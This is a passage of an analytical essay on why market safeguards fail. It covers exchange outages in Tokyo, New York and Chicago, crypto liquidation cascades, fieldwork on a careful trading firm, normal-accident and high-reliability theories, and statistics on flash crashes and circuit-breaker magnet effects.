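The exchange now had to keep trading from starting at 9:00. It had a normal halt, a market-wide halt and an emergency halt for use if the other two failed, but this was a textbook common-cause failure because all three needed files on the storage unit that had failed.

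At 8:54 staff instead cut the network connection between the brokers and the trading system. This kept new orders out, but the system already held orders that had arrived since 8:00. At 9:00 it matched them as usual, and data on the resulting trades went out for about a minute. The exchange declared those trades invalid.

By 9:26 the storage was working again, but the cut-off had left no good way to restart. If the exchange reconnected the brokers, they would receive confirmations of the invalid trades, and if it rebooted the system, it would erase orders that the brokers' computers still listed as sent. Brokers with only about 38 per cent of trading by value said they could resend their orders, and the exchange's contingency plan required 50 per cent, so the exchange closed for the day.

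The exchange's response to an earlier failure had contributed to this problem. During a halt in 2012 it refused new orders, and brokers asked it to accept them next time. Accepting orders during a halt then became the usual practice. The directors thought the damage in 2020 would probably have been smaller if the exchange had refused orders from 8:00.

Until 9:26 this was a component failure accident, in which a part and its backup had both failed. The loss of the remaining hours was closer to a normal accident, because it came from an untested and unplanned-for interaction between the early orders, the improvised cut-off and the brokers' record-keeping.

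Coupling was looser than in most market accidents because staff had nearly two hours before the opening. The directors found that the exchange had wasted some of this slack by taking its slogan, "Never Stop", too literally and treating the 8:00 and 9:00 starts as fixed.

The directors judged all the exchange's decisions on the day reasonable and held Fujitsu heavily responsible. They relied on the exchange for the facts, and one of them chaired NEC, a competitor of Fujitsu. Their account of the technical sequence is too specific for this to affect it much, but their division of the blame deserves more caution.

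### New York's extra backup

On the evening of 23 January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. They later tried to shut it down but sent the command to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) describes what followed.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
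| 11:00 p.m. | An automatic check of the backup fails, and staff mark the problem as resolved |
| 12:19 a.m. | The main system starts while the backup is still running |
| 1:01 a.m. | Both systems try to connect to the public price feed |
| 1:48 a.m. | Staff discover the backup, shut it down and restart the main system |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens without auctions in 2,824 securities |
| 9:48 a.m. | The exchange announces "STATUS: NORMAL" |
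| 10:09 a.m. | Staff discover that auctions are missing |

The check at 11 p.m. had failed both because the maintenance was unfinished and because the backup was still on. Staff knew only about the unfinished maintenance, which seemed to explain the result, so they did not look for another cause.

When the public feed opened, the backup connected first for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities and sent a leftover quote for each, with a price and quantity of zero. The exchange's main system read the same feed and treated any security with a quote there as having already had its opening auction. An opening auction gathers the waiting orders and finds one price at which to trade them.

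Staff noticed the running backup because some data messages were out of sequence. They shut it down and restarted the main system, which erased the false information. But a separate program that handled the feed's data still held the quotes and passed them on again when the main system reconnected. By about 3:33 a.m. staff believed everything was in order.

At 9:30 a.m. the main system skipped the auctions and began continuous trading. One company's shares swung by more than 27 per cent within milliseconds. Skipping the auctions also disrupted Limit Up-Limit Down, a circuit breaker that pauses trading in a share when quotes stay at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds. The opening trade normally sets the first band of the day. In 84 securities that trade was so far from the price elsewhere that it put the band in the wrong place, and ordinary quotes triggered a pause.

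The pauses nevertheless helped. Trading in the 84 securities resumed through the kind of auction they had missed at the opening, and staff discovered the missing auctions while investigating the pauses. The exchange or its members cancelled more than 4,000 trades, and the exchange paid over $5.77 million in claims and a $9 million penalty.

The exchange at first blamed a manual error in the setup of its disaster recovery system, in a statement that Markets Media (2023) reproduced. This explanation was accurate but incomplete, and it resembles the reactor builder's explanation of Three Mile Island. A mistaken command started the sequence, but it did harm only because there were two reasons for a check to fail, two systems competed for one feed, and the exchange received its own quotes back as if they were new information.

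This is the clearest normal accident of the six. Staff found and repaired the original fault more than seven hours before the opening, but its effects remained somewhere nobody thought to check. Once the market opened, nobody could have intervened before the first bad trades. The SEC found that the exchange had broken a rule by having no procedure to monitor whether auctions took place. Such monitoring would have shortened the confusion after 9:30 but would not by itself have prevented the bad opening.

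The exchange afterwards added two more safeguards of the usual kind, a second approval for failed checks and a check that the backup is off. It also reprogrammed the main system to keep its own record of auctions, which removed the loop through the public feed and made the system simpler.

### The backup site that CME did not use

CME Group, which operates the Chicago futures exchange, had a backup site near New York when its main data centre in Aurora, Illinois, failed on 28 November 2025. CyrusOne, which owns the data centre, told Bloomberg that staff and contractors there had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Awesome Capital's *CME data center shutdown attributable to human error* (2025). Several cooling units failed together. Fortune (2025) reported that temperatures inside rose above 38°C despite the cold outside.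 CME said the data centre's first attempts at repair had made the problem worse, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*.

Trading in futures on everything from gold to share indexes stopped for more than ten hours. CME's recovery plan called for a move to the New York site, but CME decided against it because its information suggested the outage would be short, a person familiar with the matter told Insurance Journal (2025).

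An example with invented numbers shows why this decision is difficult. Suppose moving to the backup site takes three hours, and the engineers think there is an 80 per cent chance of repairing the fault in one hour and a 20 per cent chance that the repair will take eleven. Waiting for the repair, however long it takes, means an average delay of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 hours. This is the same as the delay from moving at once, so the two options seem equally good.

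A better plan is to wait one hour and move if the fault is still there. This loses one hour in the good case and four in the bad one, an average of 1.6 hours. Waiting at first can therefore be right even if the outage turns out to be long, provided someone has set a time to reconsider. In Tokyo, staff set an 8:30 deadline for deciding whether to halt trading, but none of their three halts worked when they reached it.

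The example leaves out the risk of switching to the backup. Traders would have to connect to different machines, and the New York accident shows what can happen when a main system and its backup are not properly separated. An exchange that has rarely used its backup outside of tests has good reason to hesitate, which makes the backup less valuable in practice than in theory.

The outage was a component failure accident because the failures followed a foreseeable sequence. Undrained cooling towers freeze, the cooling stops, the computers overheat and the market closes. CyrusOne had a procedure to prevent this. If its staff had often skipped the procedure and managers knew, the outage would be better described as negligence, but press reports and company statements are not enough to establish whether that happened. Their only accounts of who misjudged the repair come from the companies themselves.

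### Automatic liquidation in cryptocurrency markets

As a safeguard, cryptocurrency exchanges sell traders' leveraged positions when prices fall. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that evening. Over about a day, the exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to a widely quoted count by the data firm CoinGlass.

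Much of this trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and have no end date. With a leverage of 10, a trader who deposits $1,000 can buy contracts on 100 coins at $100 each. If the price drops to $90, the deposit is gone. To protect itself and the traders on the other side, the exchange closes the position a little earlier, at perhaps $91. This automatic liquidation happens without a margin call, so the trader has no time to find more money.

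If buyers are scarce, the exchange may get only $85 a coin. The loss is then $1,500, $500 more than the deposit. An insurance fund, built up from fees and earlier liquidations, pays the difference. When the fund cannot cover it, the exchange turns to automatic deleveraging. It picks traders who had bet on a fall, usually starting with those who have the largest profits and the highest leverage, and closes their contracts against the failed one at $90. A trader who had sold at $100 makes $10 a coin instead of the $15 available at the market price.

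Liquidation sells into a falling market and can set off further liquidations, as a leveraged fund's forced sales can. Automatic deleveraging pairs a losing contract with an existing winning one, so it adds no sale to the order book and stops the chain of liquidations on that exchange.

But some of the traders it picks had sold contracts to hedge, not to bet on a fall. A market maker, for example, may own 100 coins elsewhere and have sold 100 contracts to cancel out the risk. Once the exchange closes the contracts, a further drop from $85 to $70 costs the market maker $1,500 with nothing to offset it. The market maker then has reason to stop quoting or to sell the coins, perhaps on another exchange, so a safeguard that protects one exchange can shift selling to others.

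Binance's method of valuing collateral caused a separate problem. Binance, the largest exchange, used prices from its own market to value the tokens that customers had put up as security. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere, and some customers lost positions as a result. Binance later compensated them, and said that the worst of this happened after the wider market had reached its low. If so, the problem cannot have caused the main fall.

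The main cascade looks like a component failure accident, because the exchanges had published the steps in their rules and anyone could have worked out the order. The failure of collateral prices is a better candidate for a normal accident. Both classifications are provisional, because the accounts come largely from the exchanges and commercial data firms and are much less complete than the official record of the Flash Crash.

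### Comparing the six accidents

| Accident | Failed or did harm | Helped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Limit that could not stop orders; removal of the new code | Nothing in time | Plain negligence |
| Tokyo, 2020 | Backup storage; three halts that needed the failed unit | Network cut-off | Component failure accident, then a normal accident |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Warnings the trader could dismiss; monitoring teams | Fixed limits and automatic suspensions | Plain negligence |
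| New York, 2023 | Backup left running | Trading pauses | Normal accident |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Automatic liquidation | Automatic deleveraging, in part | Component failure accident (provisional) |
| CME, 2025 | Backup site not used; first repairs | Nothing known | Component failure accident |

A safeguard clearly started the accident only in New York, where it could not have happened without a backup system. The backups in Tokyo and Chicago did not help, but the exchanges would have been no better off without them. Automatic liquidation is harder to judge, because without it the losses would have fallen on the exchanges or on other traders. These cases only weakly support the idea that safeguards cause accidents, but they show that several safeguards can depend on the same part, and that a safeguard is weak if it relies on someone reading a message.

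The attempted repairs fit Perrow's theory better. Knight's staff and the engineers in Aurora made their problems worse, and the staff in New York wrongly thought they had fixed theirs. In each case the people closest to the problem were allowed to act, as Perrow recommends for complex systems, but they misunderstood it.

The verdicts also depend on who wrote the evidence. The SEC has to identify a broken rule in an enforcement order, so it concentrates on missing controls and doesn't have to consider whether a better-run firm might have had the same accident. Knight and the New York Stock Exchange settled without admitting or denying its findings, and no court tested them. Someone looking for interactions could use the same facts to describe Knight's accident as a normal accident.

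### Accidents that leave no report

A safeguard that works usually leaves nothing to investigate. Suppose traders across a market mistype 1,000 very large orders a year, and a limit stops 990 of them. The other ten cause accidents, and investigators find each time that the limit failed. If the limit stopped only half the orders, investigators would reach the same finding 500 times. Nobody could tell the better limit from a single report, or from the share of investigated accidents in which the limit failed, since that share is 100 per cent in both cases.

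This selection problem makes safeguards look worse than they are. A smaller bias makes them look better, because they can also do harm that is too minor or scattered for anyone to investigate. A limit that stops 990 mistaken orders may also block thousands of good ones, and a program that withdraws a firm's offers too readily may make trading slightly more expensive every day.

Investigators can partly correct for the problem when an accident passes through several layers of safeguards. The Citigroup notices record both what the limits stopped and what got past them, so readers can estimate the share stopped, which most reports don't allow. Controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion order, or 94 per cent. But this figure covers one order on one morning, and it was recorded only because the remaining 6 per cent moved the market.

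Some of the missing evidence exists in the logs that trading firms and exchanges keep of orders their systems reject. Staff could sort a sample of these orders into real mistakes and false alarms. A regulator who collected these counts from many firms, and the number of orders each firm sent, could compare accident rates under different safeguards. The comparison would still miss accidents that people avoided by being more careful, or made more likely by being less careful, because they knew the safeguard was there.

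## What fieldwork in trading firms shows

Accident reports leave out the days when a precaution worked or wasn't needed, but researchers who spend time inside trading firms can see some of those days. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draw on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020. Most of the interviewees worked at firms that specialize in automated trading, and the rest included brokers, regulators and exchange officials.

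Min and Borch also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades its own money, mainly in futures on the Chicago exchange. Since 2014 it has relied entirely on machine learning, so a program works out trading strategies from data and no trader writes them. The two sociologists visited three times over a year and a half, for a couple of days each time. They interviewed 18 people, some repeatedly, and read 324 pages of confidential documents, including reports on past incidents.

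### Five habits of reliable organizations

Min and Borch asked whether a trading firm could work like a high-reliability organization, one that does dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) traces the idea to Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. These researchers began studying how organizations with dangerous technology avoid accidents, partly in reaction to Perrow. Their best-known cases are aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

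Karl Weick and his colleagues later summarized the findings as five habits. People in these organizations look for small failures and report them. They distrust the first simple explanation of a problem, and they pay close attention to day-to-day operations. They prepare to recover from trouble as well as to prevent it. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. Dietterich adds that anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

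These scholars also answer Perrow's dilemma about central control and local decisions. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a high-reliability organization centralizes its policies and culture but leaves decisions to the people nearest the problem. Because everyone has learned the same priorities, they can act quickly and consistently without orders.

### The cut cables

In February 2017, Tyler Capital's trading program was running on a server beside the Chicago exchange's computers in Aurora, Illinois, while staff monitored it from London. A ship dragging its anchor cut both of their network provider's high-speed transatlantic cables, which the provider had laid far apart so that a single accident would not cut both.

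The program could still trade, but the staff had lost the fast connection they used to monitor its orders. After an automatic alert, the head of trading started a procedure that the firm had written in advance. He looked for the cause with the firm's engineers, the network provider and the exchange, and switched to the exchange's manual monitoring tool, which was slightly slower than the lost connection. He decided that the tool was not good enough and used the kill switch, which took the firm out of the market. The whole response took less than 30 minutes from when the firm learned of the fault.

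The connection came back about twelve hours later. Staff then checked the system, reconciled every order and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. Afterwards they reviewed the cause and their own response. Min and Borch find all five habits in this episode.

| Habit | What Tyler Capital did |
|---|---|
| Looking for small failures | Treated the loss of monitoring as serious although trading was unaffected |
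| Distrusting simple explanations | Considered what else a lost connection might mean |
| Attention to operations | Monitored its network as well as its trading program |
| Preparing to recover | Ran a backup network, checked the system and reviewed the response |
| Deferring to expertise | Let the head of trading lead, not the machine-learning specialists |

The habits are so broad that almost any competent response would show most of them. Tyler Capital's reason for stopping is more distinctive. It used the kill switch only because it could no longer watch its program closely enough, whereas Min and Borch say trading firms routinely use the switch when they are losing too much money.

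Half an hour is still a long time in an automated market, since Knight Capital ruined itself in 45 minutes. Min and Borch acknowledge this. They expect most firms to react much faster to a fault in the trading itself, but conclude that firms need automatic safeguards as well as good habits. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites a similar argument by Aldridge and Krawciw that risk monitoring should run as fast as the trading it oversees. Paul Scharre, whom Min and Borch quote, goes further in a book on autonomous weapons. He argues that once a fully autonomous system is running, the people who make an organization reliable are not there to intervene, so the machine itself would have to be highly reliable, and he knows of no precedent for that.

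### A rehearsed disaster

In autumn 2018, Tyler Capital hired a US law firm to test it with an imaginary market disaster and a mock court case. The exercise was meant to show whether the trading system could withstand an extreme event and whether staff could then answer a regulator's questions.

In the scenario, several failures made the firm's trading strategies interact badly. The system built up large, aggressive positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was not working. To create the scenario, staff had to let the system do things its controls normally forbid. The lawyers concluded that the existing protections were "extremely strong", and the firm tightened some of its monitoring procedures as a result.

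This is close to what normal accident theory would recommend, because the scenario combined several failures instead of testing them one at a time. But people had to think of the combination first, and the theory is about combinations that nobody has thought of. The verdict also came from lawyers the firm was paying. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021), a practitioner's paper, also warns that a program may run smoothly with five shares in a simulation and fail with 500 in a real market, and that the risk is especially high if the kill switch is what fails.

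### What European rules leave to the firm

Tyler Capital went well beyond what the law clearly required. MiFID II, the EU directive that is the main law on algorithmic trading, took effect in 2018. It requires firms to have "effective" systems and "suitable" risk controls, to test and monitor them properly, and to plan for failures. It does not define "effective" or "suitable", so Min and Borch think a firm could comply on paper while doing little for market stability.

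However, Mondaq's *mifid monitor q1 2026* (2026) mentions a separate technical standard on how these firms must organize themselves, so the directive's wording alone exaggerates their freedom. Even so, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), reported that national supervisors had diverged in how they oversee order checks, governance, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. It issued guidance in February 2026 to make their oversight more consistent. The guidance is not binding, and nobody has to explain a decision to depart from it, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

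Even imperfect rules can change how a firm works internally. Min and Borch cite Nathan Coombs's study of a 2013 German law that made firms label each order with the algorithm that had produced it. The law was meant to help regulators trace trading decisions, but Coombs found that it also gave firms' compliance officers more power and brought them closer to the trading.

In their wider interviews, Min and Borch found that firms generally had kill switches, tested strategies on past data and increased trade sizes gradually. They do not report how many firms took each of these precautions, or how well.

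### One unusually careful firm

Min and Borch say that Tyler Capital had probably gone further than most trading firms in adopting these habits, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical. It is still a useful addition to the research on high reliability because most of the organizations that researchers had praised were public bodies with few competitors, while Tyler Capital is a private firm in a competitive business. But it trades its owners' money, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. A broker like Knight, with customers waiting for their orders, would find it harder to stop for twelve hours.

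The firm also agreed to be named, which is rare in this secretive industry. Min and Borch suggest that its managers saw themselves as leaders in risk management and hoped to set a standard for others. They had promoted the firm's culture before. Around 2016, about a year before the research there began, its technology chief described it as a company run as a single system in *Prop Shop Culture*, an article in the trade magazine WatersTechnology.

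To guard against flattering accounts, Min and Borch compared what people of different ranks told them and checked it against documents and their own observations. Managers supplied every document the researchers requested. This makes it unlikely that the firm's commitment was only for show. These checks help less with the cable incident, which happened nine months before the first interview at the firm, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from people's memories and the firm's own report.

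The larger gap is that they had no accident rates to compare. Because they studied only one firm, they could not tell whether Tyler Capital had fewer accidents than careless firms of the same size or had just been lucky.

### When every firm is careful

The study's most important argument is that sensible trading halts can leave a share without buyers when many firms make them at once, as in the earlier example of 20 firms with one price feed. Min and Borch's main example is the wave of data-integrity pauses in the Flash Crash, when the New York Stock Exchange's public price data for some shares ran more than 20 seconds late on average.

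MacKenzie had already suggested that those pauses may be a case of individual firms acting prudently and together causing turmoil. Min and Borch extend the point to other precautions, such as internal risk limits and stop-loss orders.

An example with invented numbers shows why the problem can grow suddenly. Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy up to an internal limit of 1,000 contracts, and a fund wants to sell 5,000. If all ten stay, each buys 500. If five leave because their data look wrong, the other five buy 1,000 each, which just covers the sale. If a sixth leaves, the remaining four can buy only 4,000, and the last 1,000 go unsold. This happens even though every firm followed its own rules and the sixth had the same good reason to leave as the first.

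The fieldwork supports only the first half of this argument, by showing that a careful firm will leave the market even when it is losing nothing and could go on trading. The evidence that such departures do harm comes from the Flash Crash, and researchers still disagree about how much the data pauses mattered there. Min and Borch do not report any disturbance when Tyler Capital left in 2017, or say how many other firms relied on the same two cables. Those firms would have had the same reason to stop at the same moment.

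### A duty to stay

Min and Borch want firms to adopt the five habits and regulators to deal separately with the links between firms. Their suggestions include less leverage, but they are cautious about how much this would achieve. A firm with no debt can still withdraw from the market because its data look wrong, and earlier reforms of leverage had not stopped disruptions that began in technical systems.

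They also suggest requiring official market makers to stay in the market when prices fall. The specialists on the old New York trading floor had such a duty, and the few who remained in 2010 reportedly calmed some of the turmoil in the Flash Crash. Duties in 2021 were much weaker. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for market makers in derivatives required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement and waived it in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility.

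A rule that requires market makers to quote for half the trading day does little in a fast crash, because a firm could be absent for four hours of an eight-hour day and the Flash Crash lasted less than half an hour. The duty would have to apply when firms most want to leave. It would also have to cover the price and size of their offers, because in 2010 some market makers met a duty to quote with offers to buy shares at one cent.

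In the example with ten firms, requiring five of them to buy up to 1,000 contracts each would be enough to absorb the sale, whatever the others did. If the fund sold 8,000 contracts, the five would reach their limits with 3,000 still unsold. A regulator could demand that they keep buying, but one of them might then fail and spread losses to others.

A duty to stay also conflicts with the kill switch. If Tyler Capital had been under such a duty in February 2017, it would have had to keep trading with a program it could not properly monitor. Min and Borch accept that regulators would have to balance the two but do not propose a rule for doing so.

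A rule could let market makers leave the market when their own systems fail, but not just because prices are moving. Tyler Capital would clearly have qualified. The firms that paused in the Flash Crash are harder to classify, because at first they could not tell data errors from a real fall in prices, and a regulator could judge their reasons only afterwards, from their records. The rule might instead require a market maker in doubt to stay in the market with smaller orders until its staff had checked the data, which would limit its losses and leave some buyers in the order book.

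Firms could also keep their right to leave but set different triggers. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a paper on automated investment platforms, proposes giving clients different risk limits so that they do not all sell at once. Among the ten buyers, one might stop buying after a fall of 3 per cent, the next after 3.5 per cent, and so on up to 7.5 per cent. After a fall of 5 per cent, five would still be buying, whereas none would be if all ten had chosen 5 per cent. Somebody would have to assign the triggers, though, and the firm with the highest trigger would carry more risk than the rest. Different price triggers would also not help against a shared fault such as a cut cable.

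### Reliability and safety

Scholars of high reliability hold that good organization can prevent accidents even where the technology is dangerous, but Perrow and Sagan doubt it. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can claim the same evidence. For example, Sagan collected near misses with nuclear weapons, and Leveson and colleagues point out that these can be taken as proof of either luck or strong defences.

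Leveson and colleagues find fault with both schools. They argue that the organizations in the high-reliability studies were not complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers left slack between aircraft, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone a landing. The researchers also chose organizations with good records, so their studies do not show that the organizations' habits produced those records. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that one common test counts an organization as highly reliable if it could have had tens of thousands of disasters that it avoided. An organization that faces a hazard every second could pass this test and still have an accident every day.

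Leveson and colleagues object that nuclear weapons and airliners are in the most dangerous cell of Perrow's chart but have very good safety records. Perrow could reply that he never expected normal accidents to be frequent. Their criticism of the chart itself is harder to answer, because he admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. They also think he was too pessimistic because he treated redundancy as the main way to make a system safer, when engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the design.

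In their view, both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it works as specified, while safety depends on how all the parts behave together. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal that the software registered as a landing, so it shut off the engines.

The distinction explains how Tyler Capital's kill switch could be right for the firm and a danger to the market. Leveson and colleagues describe a close parallel in aviation. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing, and doing so is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots still need that freedom, so the airport has to arrange its runways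 and traffic to make it safe. A single firm leaving a busy market is like the aircraft at sea, but if it leaves during a crash, it may add to a danger it cannot see.

Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem of control. Designers first state what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming within a certain distance of each other. They then make someone at each level, from the machine to the regulator, responsible for preventing it, and make sure that person has accurate information about the system. An accident means this control was inadequate, whether or not any part broke.

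For a market, the rule might be that enough offers to buy must remain near the last price. Nobody is now responsible for enforcing it across all the exchanges, and in 2010 regulators needed months to work out everything that had happened. The method would at least reveal this gap before an accident.

It is uncertain whether anyone could then close it. Leveson and colleagues list applications from the space shuttle to outpatient surgery, but none to a financial market. In one, they calculated that rushing the development of NASA's new spacecraft would shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent and make the design much less safe. NASA's managers could act on that result because they ran the programme, but a market regulator would have to impose its rule on competing firms, some of which would profit from finding a way around it.

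## Statistics on market accidents and trading halts

Accident rates would help show whether accidents became more frequent as markets automated and whether circuit breakers reduce the harm, but the fieldwork could not provide them.

### Measuring complexity and coupling

A researcher testing whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents has to measure complexity, coupling and accidents separately. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear exactly what the theory covers. He adds that it applies to very few accidents and seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. Later writers tried to rescue the theory with ideas about power and interest groups, but Hopkins thinks they replaced it instead of extending it.

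*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* describes two ways the theory can escape refutation. A long record without a normal accident does not count against it, because one may still happen. Whether an accident counts as normal also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Within the Chicago futures exchange on 6 May 2010, a large sale ran short of buyers until a pause designed for that purpose interrupted the fall, but across the whole US market the fall spread along paths that nobody had planned.

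A system's clean record may not refute Perrow's theory, but a comparison of many systems could. The theory implies that, among equally well-run systems, the more complex and tightly coupled ones should have accidents more often.

Frederick Wolf attempted such a comparison with oil refineries. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984. Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated a refinery's resources as a factor associated with coupling, presumably because a plant with spare staff and money has more slack. Resources were related to reliability with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred.

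This result fits the theory, but almost any account of accidents predicts that a refinery with more resources will be more reliable, because it can also afford newer equipment and better training. Perrow's distinctive prediction is that a lack of slack should do more harm in a complex refinery than in a simple one. A similar study of markets would need dozens of exchanges or trading firms, an agreed measure of slack, and an honest accident record from each.

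### Why counts of accidents mislead

Researchers can avoid defining complexity by counting events that a computer can find in price records, such as ultrafast extreme events, or mini flash crashes. The data firm Nanex defines one as a move in a share's price of more than 0.8 per cent in one direction, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied this definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 shares in both groups.

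| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 526 | 1,461 |
| Falls | 282 | 811 |
| Rises | 244 | 650 |
| Events on the busiest day | 33 | 492 |
| Events without the busiest day | 493 | 969 |

The total number of events nearly tripled, but it only roughly doubled if the busiest day in each year is excluded. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares. Henrichs and colleagues link them to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a fall must buy as the price rises.

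A count also needs a denominator, and the right one depends on the question. If these shares had traded twice as often in 2021 as in 2014, events per trade would have been about 40 per cent higher with the busiest days included and almost unchanged without them. An investor estimating the chance of encountering a flash crash this year needs events per year, while an engineer checking whether the machinery has become less reliable needs events per order or per trade.

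The definition requires more than ten trades, so more trading can also raise the number of recorded events even if prices move exactly as before. A 1 per cent fall in a share's price in one second over eight trades does not count, but the same fall would count if trading programs split the orders into smaller pieces and it took 16 trades.

The years 2014 and 2021 also do not show the market before and after automation. Algorithms already accounted for 92 per cent of US share volume by 2019, according to figures that Henrichs and colleagues cite, and the share of high-frequency traders had peaked around the financial crisis. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), an older study from the same research group, covers 2007 and 2008, when people still did more of the trading. It used a different set of shares and less precise timestamps, so its totals are not directly comparable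 with the later ones. It shows a huge increase in mini flash crashes in September and October 2008, at the height of the crisis. Market stress and automation can both raise the count, and these studies cannot separate their effects.

Changes in the rules distort longer records of trading halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges and industry advisers prepared at the SEC's request, gives the history of market-wide halts. The first came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow Jones index was down 350 points, or 4.54 per cent. The index had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent without triggering a market-wide halt, because the threshold was by then 10 per cent.

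One way to count market accidents is to count the days on which a single index falls past a fixed threshold. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, the S&P 500 dropped at least 7 per cent below its previous close on 16 days between 1962 and early 2021, four of them in March 2020. This count includes falls caused by bad news as well as accidents. Investors in March 2020 were reacting to a pandemic, and prices would have fallen a long way even without automated trading.

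### What the short crashes show

Large price moves that quickly reverse are closer to what most people mean by a market accident, since the price before the reversal was probably wrong. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found that large reversals in individual US shares were less frequent under the Limit Up-Limit Down price bands than in the period before individual shares had any circuit breakers.

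The two studies cover different years and count different things, so this finding need not conflict with the rise in ultrafast events. Henrichs and colleagues measured recovery as the fraction of the original move that the price regains. If a stock falls from $100 to $99 and is back at $99.80 after 50 trades, its recovery ratio is 0.8. Most prices in their data stayed near the extreme at first, though a few recovered after a single trade. Whether a price would recover almost fully or only in part was largely settled within 50 to 100 trades. A count of quick reversals would therefore miss many of these events.

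The events seem to start when offers run out. In both years, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was already widening before the average event began, and the biggest jumps in quotes tended to follow periods of little trading. Most events occurred just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or just after it closed at 4 p.m., when traders cancel many orders. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that brief shortages of liquidity are the main cause and that it does not matter whether a person or a program cancels the orders.

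The evidence for the shortage is good. The claim about traders is weaker, because the data contain trades and the best quotes but do not identify who placed them. Automation could still make the shortages more common if programs withdraw faster than people do, or more often at the same moment.

There is less evidence on severity. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) found that these events widened the gap between quotes and reduced the number of shares on offer, so they did some harm beyond the trades involved. But the crash of May 2010 was far larger than a 0.8 per cent move in one share, and nobody can estimate the frequency of large crashes from that of small ones without knowing whether the same mechanism produces both. The numbers don't firmly support claims that automation has made market accidents either more frequent or less frequent. They are compatible with more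 small disturbances and fewer absurd prices.

### The magnet effect

Circuit breakers are meant to protect against market runs. A market, like a bank, can suffer a run if investors sell only because they expect other investors to sell first. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call the circuit breaker the standard tool against such runs, but "ill-understood and understudied".

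The main argument against trading halts is that traders may rush to sell before one begins. An investor who plans to sell in ten portions over an afternoon has no reason to hurry on a normal day. But if the market is down 6 per cent and trading will halt at 7 per cent, the investor may sell everything at once to avoid being trapped. When many investors do this, their selling triggers the halt they wanted to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to attract the price.

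In a theoretical model, Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) shows that traders who anticipate a halt place their orders earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices more variable and a fall steeper. The paper also considers a share that trades in a large market and a smaller one, with a halt that applies to both. Some traders move to the smaller market in anticipation of the halt, so price swings and liquidity decrease in the large market and increase in the small one. An exchange that looked only at its own prices might conclude that its circuit breaker had calmed trading when the volatility had moved to the other market.

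Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later built a model in which the magnet effect arises without panic. Vereckey explains the model for non-economists in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives, so shares are riskier to own just before one. Some investors therefore want to hold fewer shares, and the price must fall far enough to attract buyers. The downward pressure on the price grows as it nears the threshold for a halt.

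Chen and his colleagues compared the model with and without a circuit breaker and found that the breaker generally lowered prices. Near the threshold, it also made prices more volatile and sharp falls more likely than sharp rises.

A price that is close to a threshold may well reach it even if nobody rushes, so evidence of a magnet has to go beyond that. Suppose prices move at random, and that the typical move over an hour (one standard deviation) is 1 per cent. A path that touches the threshold is then equally likely to end the hour above or below it. The chance of touching it is therefore twice the chance of ending below it:

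chance of a halt = 2 × [1 − Φ(distance ÷ typical move)],

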